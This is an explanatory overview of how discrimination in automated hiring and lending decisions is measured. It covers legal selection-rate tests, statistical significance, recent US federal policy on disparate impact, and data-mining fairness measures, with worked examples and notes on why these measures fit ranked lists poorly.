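# Measures of discrimination in automated decisions, and why few of them apply directly to rankings

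## Decisions, scores and rankings

Measures of discrimination compare how groups of people fare under the same decision process. Most are defined for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to interview an applicant or grant a loan. But much of the software that employers, universities and recruiters use produces a ranked list, which someone reads from the top until they have seen enough.

A protected group consists of people who share a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, that decisions may not be based on. The comparison group is everyone else who was considered.

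### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic. The official commentary on Britain's *Equality Act 2010* (2010) gives the example of an employer who assumes that women lack the strength for a job and so hires a man instead of a woman. Investigators test for direct discrimination by varying the characteristic and keeping everything else the same. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describes an experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with pairs of invented résumés, identical except for the name. Résumés with White-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than those with Black-sounding names.

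Indirect discrimination occurs, according to the *Equality Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* (2010), when a policy that applies in the same way to everybody particularly disadvantages people with a protected characteristic, and whoever applies the policy cannot justify it. In *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)*, Hale (2017) gave the UK Supreme Court's judgment on a promotion test. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, required all staff seeking promotion to certain grades to pass a Core Skills Assessment. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at 40.3% of the rate of white candidates, and candidates aged 35 or over at 37.4% of the rate of younger ones. The likelihood of each gap arising by chance was 0.1%. Nobody knew the reason for the gaps, and the Home Office argued that the claimants had to prove it.

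Hale held that they did not. In Hale's reasoning, the disadvantage lies in the proportions who pass, so it makes no difference that some members of the group passed. Statistics can establish the disadvantage without showing what caused it. An employer can still answer the claim by showing that the rule is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim, as a fitness standard for firefighters may well be. A gap in pass rates is therefore evidence of disadvantage, but a finding of unlawful discrimination requires further argument.

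American lawyers call much the same idea disparate impact. Its official standing in the United States is now in doubt. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that in October 2026 a proposal to withdraw the decades-old federal guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring was with the White House for review.

Most measures use only outcomes, so they can't distinguish a gap produced by a prejudiced manager from one produced by a neutral rule. This is one reason why the measures in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) mostly address indirect discrimination, where the issue is the size of the group's disadvantage.

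### One system, three outputs

Hiring software can produce several kinds of output. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which governs audits of such software in the city, covers scores (such as a rating of a candidate's technical skills), recommendations (such as whether to interview a candidate), rankings (such as a list of candidates ordered by how well their cover letters match the job description), tags and categories. A recommendation on whether to interview someone is a yes/no decision. A score gives each person a number, while a ranking puts people in order and need not give them any number beyond their position.

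One system can produce a score, a ranking and a decision. *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) gives an example with eight university applicants. Each applicant's score is the sum of a school grade average and two results from the SAT, an American admissions test, all converted to a scale from 1 to 5. The university sorts the applicants by score and interviews the top four.

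| Applicant | Sex | Grades | Verbal SAT | Maths SAT | Score | Position | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | male | 4 | 5 | 5 | 14 | 1 | yes |
| c | male | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 2 | yes |
| d | female | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 | 3 | yes |
| e | male | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 4 | yes |
| f | female | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 5 | no |
| k | female | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 6 | no |
| l | male | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 | no |
| o | female | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | no |

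Each step discards information. Sorting keeps the order but loses the distances. Two points separate b from c and only one separates c from d, but their positions are just 1, 2 and 3. Cutting the list loses the order as well. After the cut, b and e have the same outcome, and so do f and o, although f missed an interview by one place and o by four. A reader cannot recover the scores from the ranking alone, or the ranking from the list of interviewees alone.

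The cut-off is the point at which selection or reading stops. When it is a position in the list, it is written k, and here k is 4. An institution can also cut on the score itself, for instance by interviewing everyone with 10 points or more. The two methods pick the same people from these eight applicants, but their results can differ when the applicants change. If a ninth applicant arrives with 11 points, e still has the 10 points needed for an interview under the score threshold, but drops to fifth place and loses the interview under the positional cut-off. Zehlike and colleagues regard this dependence on other people's outcomes as the crucial difference between ranking people and classifying them, since a classifier labels each person separately.

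*On Discrimination Discovery and Removal in Ranked Data using Causal Graph* (2018) examines whether a ranking free of discrimination stays free of it once somebody cuts it at a score threshold. The paper derives a relationship between the two cases, but only for scores that follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, and for thresholds at or above both groups' averages. So even when the scores are known, drawing a conclusion about the decision from one about the ranking requires assumptions and a proof.

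### Better and worse outcomes

Measuring a disadvantage requires knowing which outcomes are better. According to Žliobaitė, discrimination can occur only where some outcomes are superior to others, as a loan is better than no loan and an interest rate of 3% is better than one of 5%. The New York rule also covers software that sorts candidates into groups such as leadership styles. If the software assigns women to one style more often than men, this puts women at a disadvantage only if the employer prefers another style.

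It is easy to tell which outcome is favourable in a yes/no decision, and in a score once the direction of the scale is clear. It is harder in a ranking because, as Yang and Stoyanovich (2016) point out in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, positions are good or bad only relative to one another. A place in the first five is at least as good as a place in the first ten, which is at least as good as a place in the first twenty, but the list has no cutoff between people who got the favourable outcome and those who did not. The cutoff is set only when someone using the list decides how many people to interview or stops reading.

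Whether it is good to be ranked high also depends on what the ranking is used for. First place on a list of job applicants is the best position. Yang and Stoyanovich also analysed a ranking of criminal defendants by predicted risk of reoffending, where a defendant would much rather be near the bottom. The examples below all concern lists on which first place is best.

### Pool, selection rate and statistical parity

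The pool is all the people who could have been selected or ranked. Who is included in it can affect whether a court finds that a rule disadvantages a group. Alongside the promotion test case, Hale decided the claim of Mr Naeem, a Muslim prison chaplain whose pay rose with length of service. The Prison Service had employed Muslim chaplains on salaries only since 2002, so they had had less time to climb the pay scale. In April 2011 their average basic pay was £31,847, against £33,811 for Christian chaplains. The Employment Appeal Tribunal had left everyone hired before 2002 out of the comparison and found no indirect discrimination. The Supreme Court included them, because the pool should contain everyone the rule affects, and found that the pay scheme put Muslim chaplains at a disadvantage. Mr Naeem still lost, because the court let stand an earlier finding that the scheme was justified.

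A ranked list needs the same care, since it may not include the whole pool of applicants. *Testing discrimination in practice* stresses that hiring is a series of small decisions, from sourcing and screening to interviews and final selection. If a keyword filter removed a third of the applications before the software ranked the rest, a comparison within the list cannot detect anything the filter did.

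The selection rate is the share of a group's members who receive the favourable outcome:

selection rate of a group = members of the group selected ÷ members of the group in the pool

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection illustrates the selection rate with 100 Hispanic women who apply for a position. Forty of them get an interview, so their selection rate is 40%. This figure is easily confused with the group's share of the people selected, which is divided by the number of people selected rather than the number of applicants in the group. Two of the eight university applicants, c and f, are Asian, and only c gets an interview. The selection rate of Asian applicants is therefore one half, while they make up one quarter of the interviewees.

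Statistical parity is the condition that the favourable outcome is equally frequent in every group, meaning that all selection rates are equal. Yang and Stoyanovich describe it as the condition that the people who receive the favourable outcome have the same demographic make-up as the whole population. The two versions agree. If the protected and comparison groups have n₁ and n₂ members in the pool and the same selection rate r, greater than zero, then r × n₁ of the r × n₁ + r × n₂ people selected belong to the protected group. The r cancels, so the protected group's share of those selected is n₁ ÷ (n₁ + n₂), which is also its share of the pool.

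The university applicants are four women and four men. One woman and three men get interviews, so the selection rates are 25% and 75%. With four interviews, parity would require two women and two men. Zehlike and colleagues reach it by replacing e, a man with 10 points, with f, a woman with 8. Statistical parity compares selection rates and ignores scores and qualifications, which makes it simple to check but is also why many people think it incomplete.

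### Prefixes, and a list of twenty applicants

A prefix, also known as the top-k, is the first k positions of a ranked list. For the university applicants, the prefix of length 4 is b, c, d, e. If all four get the same interview on the same day, only membership in the prefix matters. The order within the prefix can also matter, for example when an interviewer may fill the places before reaching the fourth applicant.

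The proportions of men and women in a ranking can change a good deal depending on which prefix someone looks at. *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) reports search results from XING, a job platform that recruiters use mostly in German-speaking countries. In a search for an economist, men held 90% of the first ten positions and 73% of the first forty. In a search for a market research analyst, women held 80% of the first ten and 57% of the first forty. Most users do not read a long list to the end, so two recruiters with the same results may see quite different proportions, and neither has to tell the platform where they stopped.

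Readers can compare measures by hand using an invented list. Twenty people apply for a job, 12 from the comparison group and 8 from the protected group. Software ranks them as follows, with position 1 the best.

| Positions | Group | Number of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | comparison | 6 |
| 7 to 14 | protected | 8 |
| 15 to 20 | comparison | 6 |

Real lists are seldom this tidy, but the three solid blocks keep the arithmetic short. They also place the protected group behind half of the comparison group and ahead of the other half, so it is not obvious at a glance whether the list disadvantages anyone. These twenty people are the entire pool. The employer has not said how many to interview, and the list has no scores and no record of who would do the job well. Later sections apply each measure to this list, adding missing information only where a measure needs it and noting each addition.

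This difficulty arises in practice under the New York rule. The rule covers rankings, and it prescribes one calculation for software that selects or classifies candidates and another for software that scores them, but no separate calculation for software that ranks them. An auditor who has only a ranked list must therefore use a measure designed for something else, and many of the available measures require a cut-off, a weighting of positions or data on the applicants, none of which the list supplies.

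## Selection-rate tests in employment law since the 1970s

The oldest of these measures come from American employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court did not settle until 1971 whether the ban also covers a rule that an employer applies to everyone alike.

### Griggs and the statute

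*Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) concerned a power station in North Carolina where black employees had worked only in the labour department, whose best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs elsewhere in the station. On the day Title VII took effect, the company added two general aptitude tests to the high-school education it already required for jobs in the other departments. The lower courts found no intention to discriminate. The Supreme Court ruled against the requirements anyway, because Title VII also prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", unless the employer can show that they relate to job performance.

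The evidence of disadvantage was a comparison of rates. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, against 12% of black men. In another case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of black candidates had passed a set of tests that included the two used at Duke Power. Neither pair of figures described Duke Power's own applicants. The gaps were so wide that the court hardly needed a formula or threshold, and it gave neither.

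Later cases addressed what a gap proves. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion hostile to disparate-impact doctrine, recounts the doctrine's history. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), most cannery workers at an Alaskan salmon company were nonwhite and most of its other workers were white. The Supreme Court ruled that this imbalance was not sufficient evidence and required the plaintiffs to identify the specific practice that caused it. The court also made it harder for plaintiffs to defeat an employer's justification, and Congress reversed that change in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

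The 1991 Act put disparate impact into the text of Title VII and set out three steps. The plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative with less impact. Selection rates matter mainly at the first step, and the statute does not specify how large the gap must be.

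### Two or three standard deviations

Some gaps arise by chance. In 1977 the Supreme Court adopted a way of judging how likely that is, in a case about juries. The defendant in *Castaneda v. Partida* argued that Hidalgo County, Texas, kept Mexican Americans off its grand juries. They made up 79.1% of the county's population but only 339 of the 870 people it had summoned over eleven years. Random selection would have produced about 688. The court measured the shortfall in standard deviations, a standard deviation being the typical size of chance variation:

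number of standard deviations = (expected − observed) ÷ √(n × s × (1 − s))

Here n is the number of people selected and s is the group's share of the pool. With n = 870 and s = 0.791, one standard deviation is about 12 people, so the shortfall of 349 is about 29 standard deviations. The court said that in large samples a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. Chance alone produces a gap of more than two standard deviations in either direction about 5% of the time, and a gap of more than three about 0.3% of the time.

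Later that year the court applied the same arithmetic to hiring in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*. The district, in the suburbs of St Louis, had hired 405 teachers in two years, 15 of them black. In the city and the surrounding county together, 15.4% of teachers were black, which gives 62 expected black hires and a shortfall of more than six standard deviations. Without the city, which had a policy of trying to keep half its teaching staff black, the share was 5.7%, which gives 23 expected black hires and a shortfall of less than two standard deviations. The choice of labour market could therefore decide the case, and the Supreme Court sent it back for the trial court to determine which one was right.

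Both cases concerned intentional discrimination, but courts later also used the calculation in disparate-impact cases. They have not treated it as a fixed rule. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), four justices noted that the Supreme Court had never made any particular number of standard deviations decisive in employment cases.

### The four-fifths rule

A numerical threshold for the size of a gap came from the agencies that enforce the law. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Departments of Labor and Justice and the Civil Service Commission jointly issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Section 4(D) contains the four-fifths rule, which uses the impact ratio:

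impact ratio = selection rate of the protected group ÷ selection rate of the comparison group

The agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disparate impact. If an employer hires 30% of its male applicants and 21% of its female applicants, the ratio is 0.7 and the employer fails the test.

The guidelines divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and with more than two groups this choice of denominator can change the result. Suppose an employer hires 50, 40 and 38 people from three groups of 100 applicants each. The third group's ratio is 38 ÷ 50 = 0.76, which fails the test. It would pass if its rate were divided instead by the combined rate for the other two groups, which is 90 out of 200 or 45%, because the ratio would then be 0.84.

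Section 4(D) also allows exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a special recruitment drive has made the applicant pool atypical. The four justices in *Watson* called the four-fifths rule no more than a rule of thumb for courts, and researchers who ran simulations later raised further objections to ratios. New York City's audit law still uses the impact ratio, though without the 0.8 threshold.

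An employer who fails the test has not necessarily broken the law. Under the guidelines, the employer must then validate the selection procedure, for example by showing that exam scores predict job performance or that the exam's content is representative of the work.

The Supreme Court later decided at what stage to calculate the rates. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written test as the first hurdle for promotion. Among black candidates, 26 of 48 (54%) passed, compared with 206 of 259 white candidates (80%), an impact ratio of 0.68. The agency then promoted 23% of the black candidates and 14% of the white ones, and argued that this final result defeated the discrimination claim. The court disagreed because the test had still excluded the black candidates who failed it.

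### Tests for two groups and for several

The impact ratio gives the size of a gap and ignores how many people are involved. To judge whether chance could easily have produced the gap, statisticians use the z-test for two proportions:

z = (r₂ − r₁) ÷ √( r × (1 − r) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

The protected group has n₁ members in the pool and selection rate r₁, the comparison group has n₂ members and selection rate r₂, and the whole pool has selection rate r. The denominator is the standard deviation of the gap that chance would produce if both groups had the same underlying rate. Analysts usually call the gap statistically significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens 5% of the time when the underlying rates are equal. This threshold is about the lower end of the "two or three" standard deviations in *Castaneda*.

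For more than two groups, the usual choice is the chi-square test. An analyst works out how many people in each group would have been successful and unsuccessful if every group had the overall rate, and then adds up the discrepancies:

χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² ÷ expected

The promotion exams in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) are an example. In 2003 the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, examined 77 candidates for lieutenant.

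| Group | Candidates | Passed | Pass rate | Passes expected at the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43 | 25 | 58% | 19.0 |
| Black | 19 | 6 | 32% | 8.4 |
| Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20% | 6.6 |

Adding the terms for passes and failures gives a χ² of about 8.2. For three groups and a yes/no outcome, the 5% threshold is 5.99, and a value of 8.2 or more would occur about 1.7% of the time if the groups' true pass rates were equal. This is evidence that at least two of the pass rates differ, but the test doesn't identify which group is worse off. With only two groups, χ² equals z², so the two tests agree.

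New Haven's exam also produced a ranking. The city's rules allowed it to fill each vacancy only from the three highest scorers available, so only the top ten candidates were eligible for the eight vacancies, and all ten were white. The impact ratio for black candidates was 0.54 when calculated from pass rates, but zero when calculated from eligibility for the jobs.

### Size and significance

An employer can fail the four-fifths rule even when the gap in selection rates is not statistically significant, or pass it comfortably when the gap is significant.

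| Employer | Protected applicants hired | Other applicants hired | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 of 100 | 60 of 200 | 0.67 | 1.85 |
| Large | 4,800 of 10,000 | 5,000 of 10,000 | 0.96 | 2.83 |

The small employer hires 20% of one group and 30% of the other. The overall rate is 80 ÷ 300, or 0.267, so the denominator of z is √(0.267 × 0.733 × 0.015), about 0.054, and z is 0.10 ÷ 0.054, about 1.85. The ratio of the two hiring rates is well below 0.8, but chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 6.5% of the time. At the large employer the gap is only two percentage points, but the denominator is about 0.007, so z is about 2.83. Chance would produce a gap at least that large less than 0.5% of the time.

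The difference arises because z grows with the square root of the number of applicants when selection rates stay the same. If the small employer had twice as many applicants in each group and hired them at the same rates, z would be 2.61 and the gap would be significant, but the ratio would still be 0.67.

The lack of a significant result therefore does not show that the small employer treats the two groups equally. A 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.1 to 20 percentage points, so the data are consistent with almost no gap and with one twice as large as the gap observed. If the employer's underlying rates were 20% and 30%, a test on groups of 100 and 200 applicants would detect the difference only about 45% of the time. A small employer could treat one group worse for years without a significant result in any year.

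A statistically significant gap is not necessarily important. The large employer's two-point gap may come from a harmless requirement, but it also means that 200 more people would have been hired at the other group's rate. The gap would not count under the four-fifths rule alone, which is presumably why the guidelines allow smaller differences to count.

### Three assumptions

All of these calculations treat the applicants as comparable. If a larger share of men than of women holds a licence that the job requires, their selection rates will differ for that reason, and neither the ratio nor z can separate that effect from discrimination.

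The significance tests also assume that the decisions are independent. A fixed number of vacancies violates this assumption, because selecting one applicant leaves fewer places for the others, but it makes little difference to z. For 300 applicants, the exact correction changes the denominator by less than 0.2%. Repeated applications are a bigger problem. If 300 people each apply for ten jobs and the software gives each person the same result every time, an analyst who counts 3,000 separate decisions will get a z about three times too large.

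The third assumption is that everyone has a fixed yes/no outcome, but the list of twenty applicants provides none until someone chooses a cut-off. If the employer interviews the first eight, it interviews 2 of the 8 protected applicants and 6 of the 12 others. The impact ratio is 0.5, which clearly fails the four-fifths rule, but z is only 1.12. With so few people, an exact calculation is safer than z, and it gives a similar answer. If the employer drew eight names by lot, two or fewer would belong to the protected group about 26% of the time. If the employer instead interviews the first ten people from the same ranking, both selection rates are 50%, the ratio is 1 and z is 0.

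### Federal policy in 2025 and 2026

The federal government turned against disparate-impact liability in April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) quotes the order's aim of ending the use of such liability "to the maximum degree possible". In December 2025 the Justice Department published a rule removing disparate impact from its regulations on federally funded programmes. The EEOC decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission gave up such cases in August 2026.

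On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that the Uniform Guidelines were unconstitutional. The Office of Personnel Management, successor to the Civil Service Commission, then removed references to them from its federal hiring rules. The change took effect on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, but federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures.

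The government's *Executive Order Review Search Results* show that the EEOC and the Justice Department each submitted the proposal to rescind the guidelines themselves to the White House, in entries dated 16 October, but show no corresponding submission from the Department of Labor. Both submissions were still pending on a list whose latest entries date from 21 October. The EEOC's agenda gave November 2026 for the final rule and January 2027 for its effective date. The law firm Ogletree Deakins cautions that agenda dates are estimates and that obligations change only when an agency publishes a final rule with an effective date.

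Rescinding the guidelines would not change Title VII. Ogletree Deakins explain that the statute contains both the plaintiff's claim and the employer's defence, and that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it. Employers would lose an officially approved method of validating their tests, and it is uncertain whether courts would still treat the guidelines' principles as persuasive. The four-fifths rule would lose its official standing at the EEOC, but expert witnesses could still calculate the same ratio. Crowell & Moring note that the June opinion also lacks the force of law, although they expect employers to use its arguments in court.

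Changes to record-keeping could matter more for measurement. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and job category (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Those reports count employees, not applicants, so nobody could calculate a selection rate from them alone. The guidelines' own record-keeping rules are more useful because they require records that let people analyze selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. The EEOC plans to rescind these rules too, through a separate proposal that requires public comment. In June, however, the White House office that reviews federal paperwork had extended approval for the data collection under the guidelines to June 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026).

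### The case for and against disparate-impact liability

Critics mainly argue that the threat of liability pushes employers to make decisions by race. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so an employer who wants to avoid lawsuits has a reason to adjust the results to reduce the disparity. It cites *Ricci*, in which New Haven threw out its exam results because it feared a lawsuit by minority candidates, and firefighters who had done well sued instead. The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters, holding that the city needed a strong basis in evidence that it would have been liable, and that a statistical disparity alone fell far short of this. The Office of Legal Counsel says the incentive was strong enough to make the city act even though it faced no actual liability, which is its reply to the objection that the case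 proves the law already punishes race-based adjustments.

A second complaint concerns the cost of validation studies, for which the guidelines list between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of study, by the Office of Legal Counsel's count. The office proposes treating common requirements as job related unless they have no plausible connection to the work, and using disparate impact only to uncover likely intentional discrimination. This is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. The office's opinion presumes that aptitude tests and high-school graduation, among other requirements, are job related, but the Supreme Court struck down much the same requirements in 1971 despite the trial court's finding that there was no discriminatory intent. The office answers that the company's history of segregation made intent a serious possibility regardless of that finding.

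Supporters argue from the purpose of a selection procedure. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues that the legal test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires, and that this test protects qualified workers of all backgrounds. Burrows is particularly concerned about software that rejects qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. Epstein Becker Green report that Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic appointee, also cited the biases of AI hiring tools in objecting to the agency's new enforcement plan. If nobody can explain why a program rejects more women than men, a plaintiff will struggle to prove that anyone intended it, and a rule that depends on intent gives the employer little reason to find out.

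The two sides disagree more about the legal consequences of the statistics than about the statistics themselves. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that statistical disparities can help prove intentional discrimination, which is how the Supreme Court used them in *Castaneda* and *Hazelwood*. If its view prevails, litigants will still need to compare selection rates and argue about the pool.

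## Differences and ratios in data mining, 2008 to 2017

In the court cases above, someone had complained about a particular exam or employer, so it was clear which decision to examine. From 2008, computer scientists began searching databases of past decisions for discrimination that nobody had reported. They also trained software on those decisions while trying to stop it from repeating the discrimination. Both tasks require a numerical measure of discrimination, either to pick out the worst cases or to give a program something to minimise.

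### Searching records for discriminatory rules

Three computer scientists at the University of Pisa, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, were the first to do this, in *Discrimination aware data mining* (2008). Data mining is the automated search for patterns in large sets of records. *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, 2010) describes the procedure more fully. An analyst lists the groups that might suffer discrimination. A program then extracts rules of the form "people with these characteristics get this decision" and calculates how often each rule holds with and without the protected characteristic.

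In their example, 25% of people in New York City have a bad credit rating, but 75% of black people in the city do. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the extended lift, or elift:

elift = rate of the decision in the protected group ÷ rate of the decision among everyone in the same context

Here the elift is 3. The analyst chooses a threshold and treats any rule that reaches it as discriminatory.

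The 2008 paper showed that deleting race from the records does not solve the problem. Suppose the records show that 95% of people in one neighbourhood have a bad rating, and census data show that 80% of its residents are black. Even if the 5 in every 100 residents with a good rating are all black, 75 of the 80 black residents have a bad rating. That is 94%, almost four times the city's rate. This is a version of redlining, in which lenders exclude an ethnic group by refusing the whole neighbourhood where it lives.

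The Pisa team tried the method on a public dataset of 1,000 German bank customers. Even when they required each rule to cover at least 1% of the customers, the program found 1.45 million rules that mentioned a protected group. With so many rules, some will look discriminatory by chance. One rule from a search that allowed rarer patterns had an elift of 9, but it concerned 18 people with large savings and one to four years in their jobs. Two of the 18 had a bad rating, and both were over 52.

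*Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2009) therefore added tests of statistical significance. These help when a rule covers few decisions, but they don't correct for the number of rules tested. Even if group membership had no bearing on any decision, a test at the 5% level could flag about 70,000 of the 1.45 million rules.

### One table, several measures

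The 2009 paper also based its measures on existing laws and calculated them all from a table of how many people in each of two groups did and did not obtain a benefit. According to *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2012), British law mentions the difference between the groups' rates, the EU's Court of Justice has given more weight to the ratio of their denial rates, and American courts mainly use the ratio of their selection rates.

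The same group is worse off under all of these measures, because a group with a higher denial rate has a lower selection rate. However, the apparent severity of a case can vary widely between measures. In one part of the German data, 11 of the 13 women who were not single (84.6%) had a good credit rating and two had a bad one, while 96.3% of everyone in the same context had a good rating. Ruggieri and colleagues calculate an elift of 0.88 for good ratings, which looks mild, and 4.15 for bad ones, which looks severe.

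The choice of measure affects which cases an analyst investigates. Pedreschi and colleagues ranked the rules from the German data by each measure and kept the worst 1,000. An analyst who used the ratio of selection rates would have missed a rule under which the protected group's denial rate was 7.8 times that of other people. Of the measures that compare the two groups directly, the European and American ratios produced the lists of worst cases that overlapped least.

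### A number for software to minimise

In 2010 Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer used a difference to correct a classifier, a program that assigns people to categories such as "accept" and "reject". Their concern, as TU Delft's *Test of Time Award for CYS paper* (2020) summarises it, was that the decisions from which a classifier learns may themselves be discriminatory, and that the law forbids repeating them. They measured discrimination by the mean difference, which they called the discrimination score:

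mean difference = selection rate of the comparison group − selection rate of the protected group

*Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2017) explains how the most successful of Calders and Verwer's methods works. The method uses naive Bayes, which estimates how strongly each characteristic is associated with each outcome and then combines the estimates as if the characteristics were unrelated. It in effect trains a separate model for each group and calculates the mean difference of the resulting decisions. If the mean difference is above zero, the program adjusts the counts on which the models rely. When the classifier accepts fewer people than were accepted in the original data, the program moves a small amount of weight from rejections to acceptances in the protected group. Otherwise, it moves some from acceptances to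 rejections in the comparison group. It repeats this until the mean difference is close to zero, keeping the total number of acceptances near its original level.

With two groups and a yes/no decision, a mean difference of zero is the same as statistical parity. Reducing the mean difference to zero therefore removes the whole gap between the groups, including any part that has a legitimate explanation. According to Žliobaitė, it nevertheless became the most popular measure in early research on non-discriminatory software.

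### Four kinds of measure

By 2015 researchers often proposed a new measure together with an algorithm that optimised it, so their results were hard to compare. Žliobaitė's survey, a 2015 preprint that appeared in a journal in 2017, sorted the measures into four kinds:

| Kind | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| Statistical tests | whether a gap between groups is larger than chance would explain |
| Absolute measures | how large the gap is |
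| Conditional measures | how large the gap is after allowing for legitimate explanations |
| Structural measures | how many individuals suffer discrimination |

Žliobaitė gives a historical reason for this order. Researchers began by testing whether discrimination was present, then measured its extent, and later used conditional measures, such as the unexplained difference, to ask how much of it other characteristics could explain. Structural measures, such as situation testing, grew out of the search for discriminatory rules and mainly address direct discrimination.

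This history is approximate. American agencies adopted the impact ratio, an absolute measure, in 1978, a year after the Supreme Court began measuring disparities in standard deviations. The Pisa team's elift was partly conditional from the start, because it compared people in the same context, such as applicants for the same type of loan. Žliobaitė classes elift as absolute because the version in her survey compares the protected group with the whole pool.

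Most absolute measures compare two groups. With several protected groups, an analyst can compare every pair, each group with everyone else, or each group with the most favoured one. On the advice of legal experts, Žliobaitė recommends reporting the largest disparity found.

### The absolute measures

In the formulas below, r₁ is the protected group's selection rate, r₂ is the comparison group's and r is the whole pool's. The last two columns show each measure for the twenty-applicant list when the top five are hired and when the top eight are hired. Hiring five gives r₁ = 0/8 and r₂ = 5/12, and hiring eight gives r₁ = 2/8 and r₂ = 6/12.

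| Measure | Formula | No discrimination | Maximum discrimination | Top five hired | Top eight hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | r₂ − r₁ | 0 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Normalised difference | (r₂ − r₁) ÷ largest possible gap | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Impact ratio | r₁ ÷ r₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Elift | r₁ ÷ r | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Odds ratio | r₁(1 − r₂) ÷ r₂(1 − r₁) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
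| Normalised mutual information | I ÷ √(H(decision) × H(group)) | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The mean difference also works for amounts such as salaries, where it is the gap between the groups' averages. For hiring decisions, it reaches 1 only if the employer hires everyone in the comparison group and nobody in the protected group.

This table applies elift to selections, so low values are bad for the protected group, whereas the Pisa team's examples applied it to denials, where high values are bad. The survey's preprint has the comparison group's rate in the numerator, which contradicts both the Pisa definition and the survey's own table of limits.

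The odds ratio compares the two groups' odds of selection, which are the number of people selected divided by the number not selected. When the employer hires eight people, the odds are 2 to 6 for the protected group and 6 to 6 for the comparison group, so the ratio is one third. Unlike the ratio of rates, the odds ratio contains the same information whether an analyst counts selections or denials, because switching between them only inverts the ratio. The preprint's formula is inverted relative to its table of limits, so a value of 3 in one corresponds to one third in the other.

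Mutual information measures how much someone learns about the decision from knowing a person's group. The calculation compares how often each combination of decision and group occurs with how often it would occur if the two were unrelated:

I = sum of p(decision, group) × log₂( p(decision, group) ÷ (p(decision) × p(group)) )

The sum covers the four combinations, and p is the share of people in each. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and equals −sum of p × log₂ p. When the employer hires the top five, I is about 0.22 and the denominator about 0.89, which gives 0.25. The measure equals 1 only when the decision coincides exactly with group membership. It does not show which group is favoured, so it would give the same result if an employer favoured the protected group by the same amount.

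Balanced residuals apply to predictions and require a record of what actually happened. A residual is the actual outcome minus the predicted one:

balanced residuals = average residual in the protected group − average residual in the comparison group

Zero means the model underestimates or overestimates both groups equally. With yes/no outcomes, the maximum is 2, which occurs if the model wrongly rejects everyone in the protected group and wrongly accepts everyone in the comparison group. The twenty-applicant list does not include actual outcomes, so nobody can calculate this measure for it.

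Žliobaitė advises caution with balanced residuals because the recorded outcomes may themselves be discriminatory. Suppose an employer used to hire 20% of one group and 50% of the other, with no good reason for the difference. A model that reproduces those decisions perfectly has residuals of zero and appears fair. A model that gives everyone a 50% chance treats the groups equally, but its balanced residuals are −0.3.

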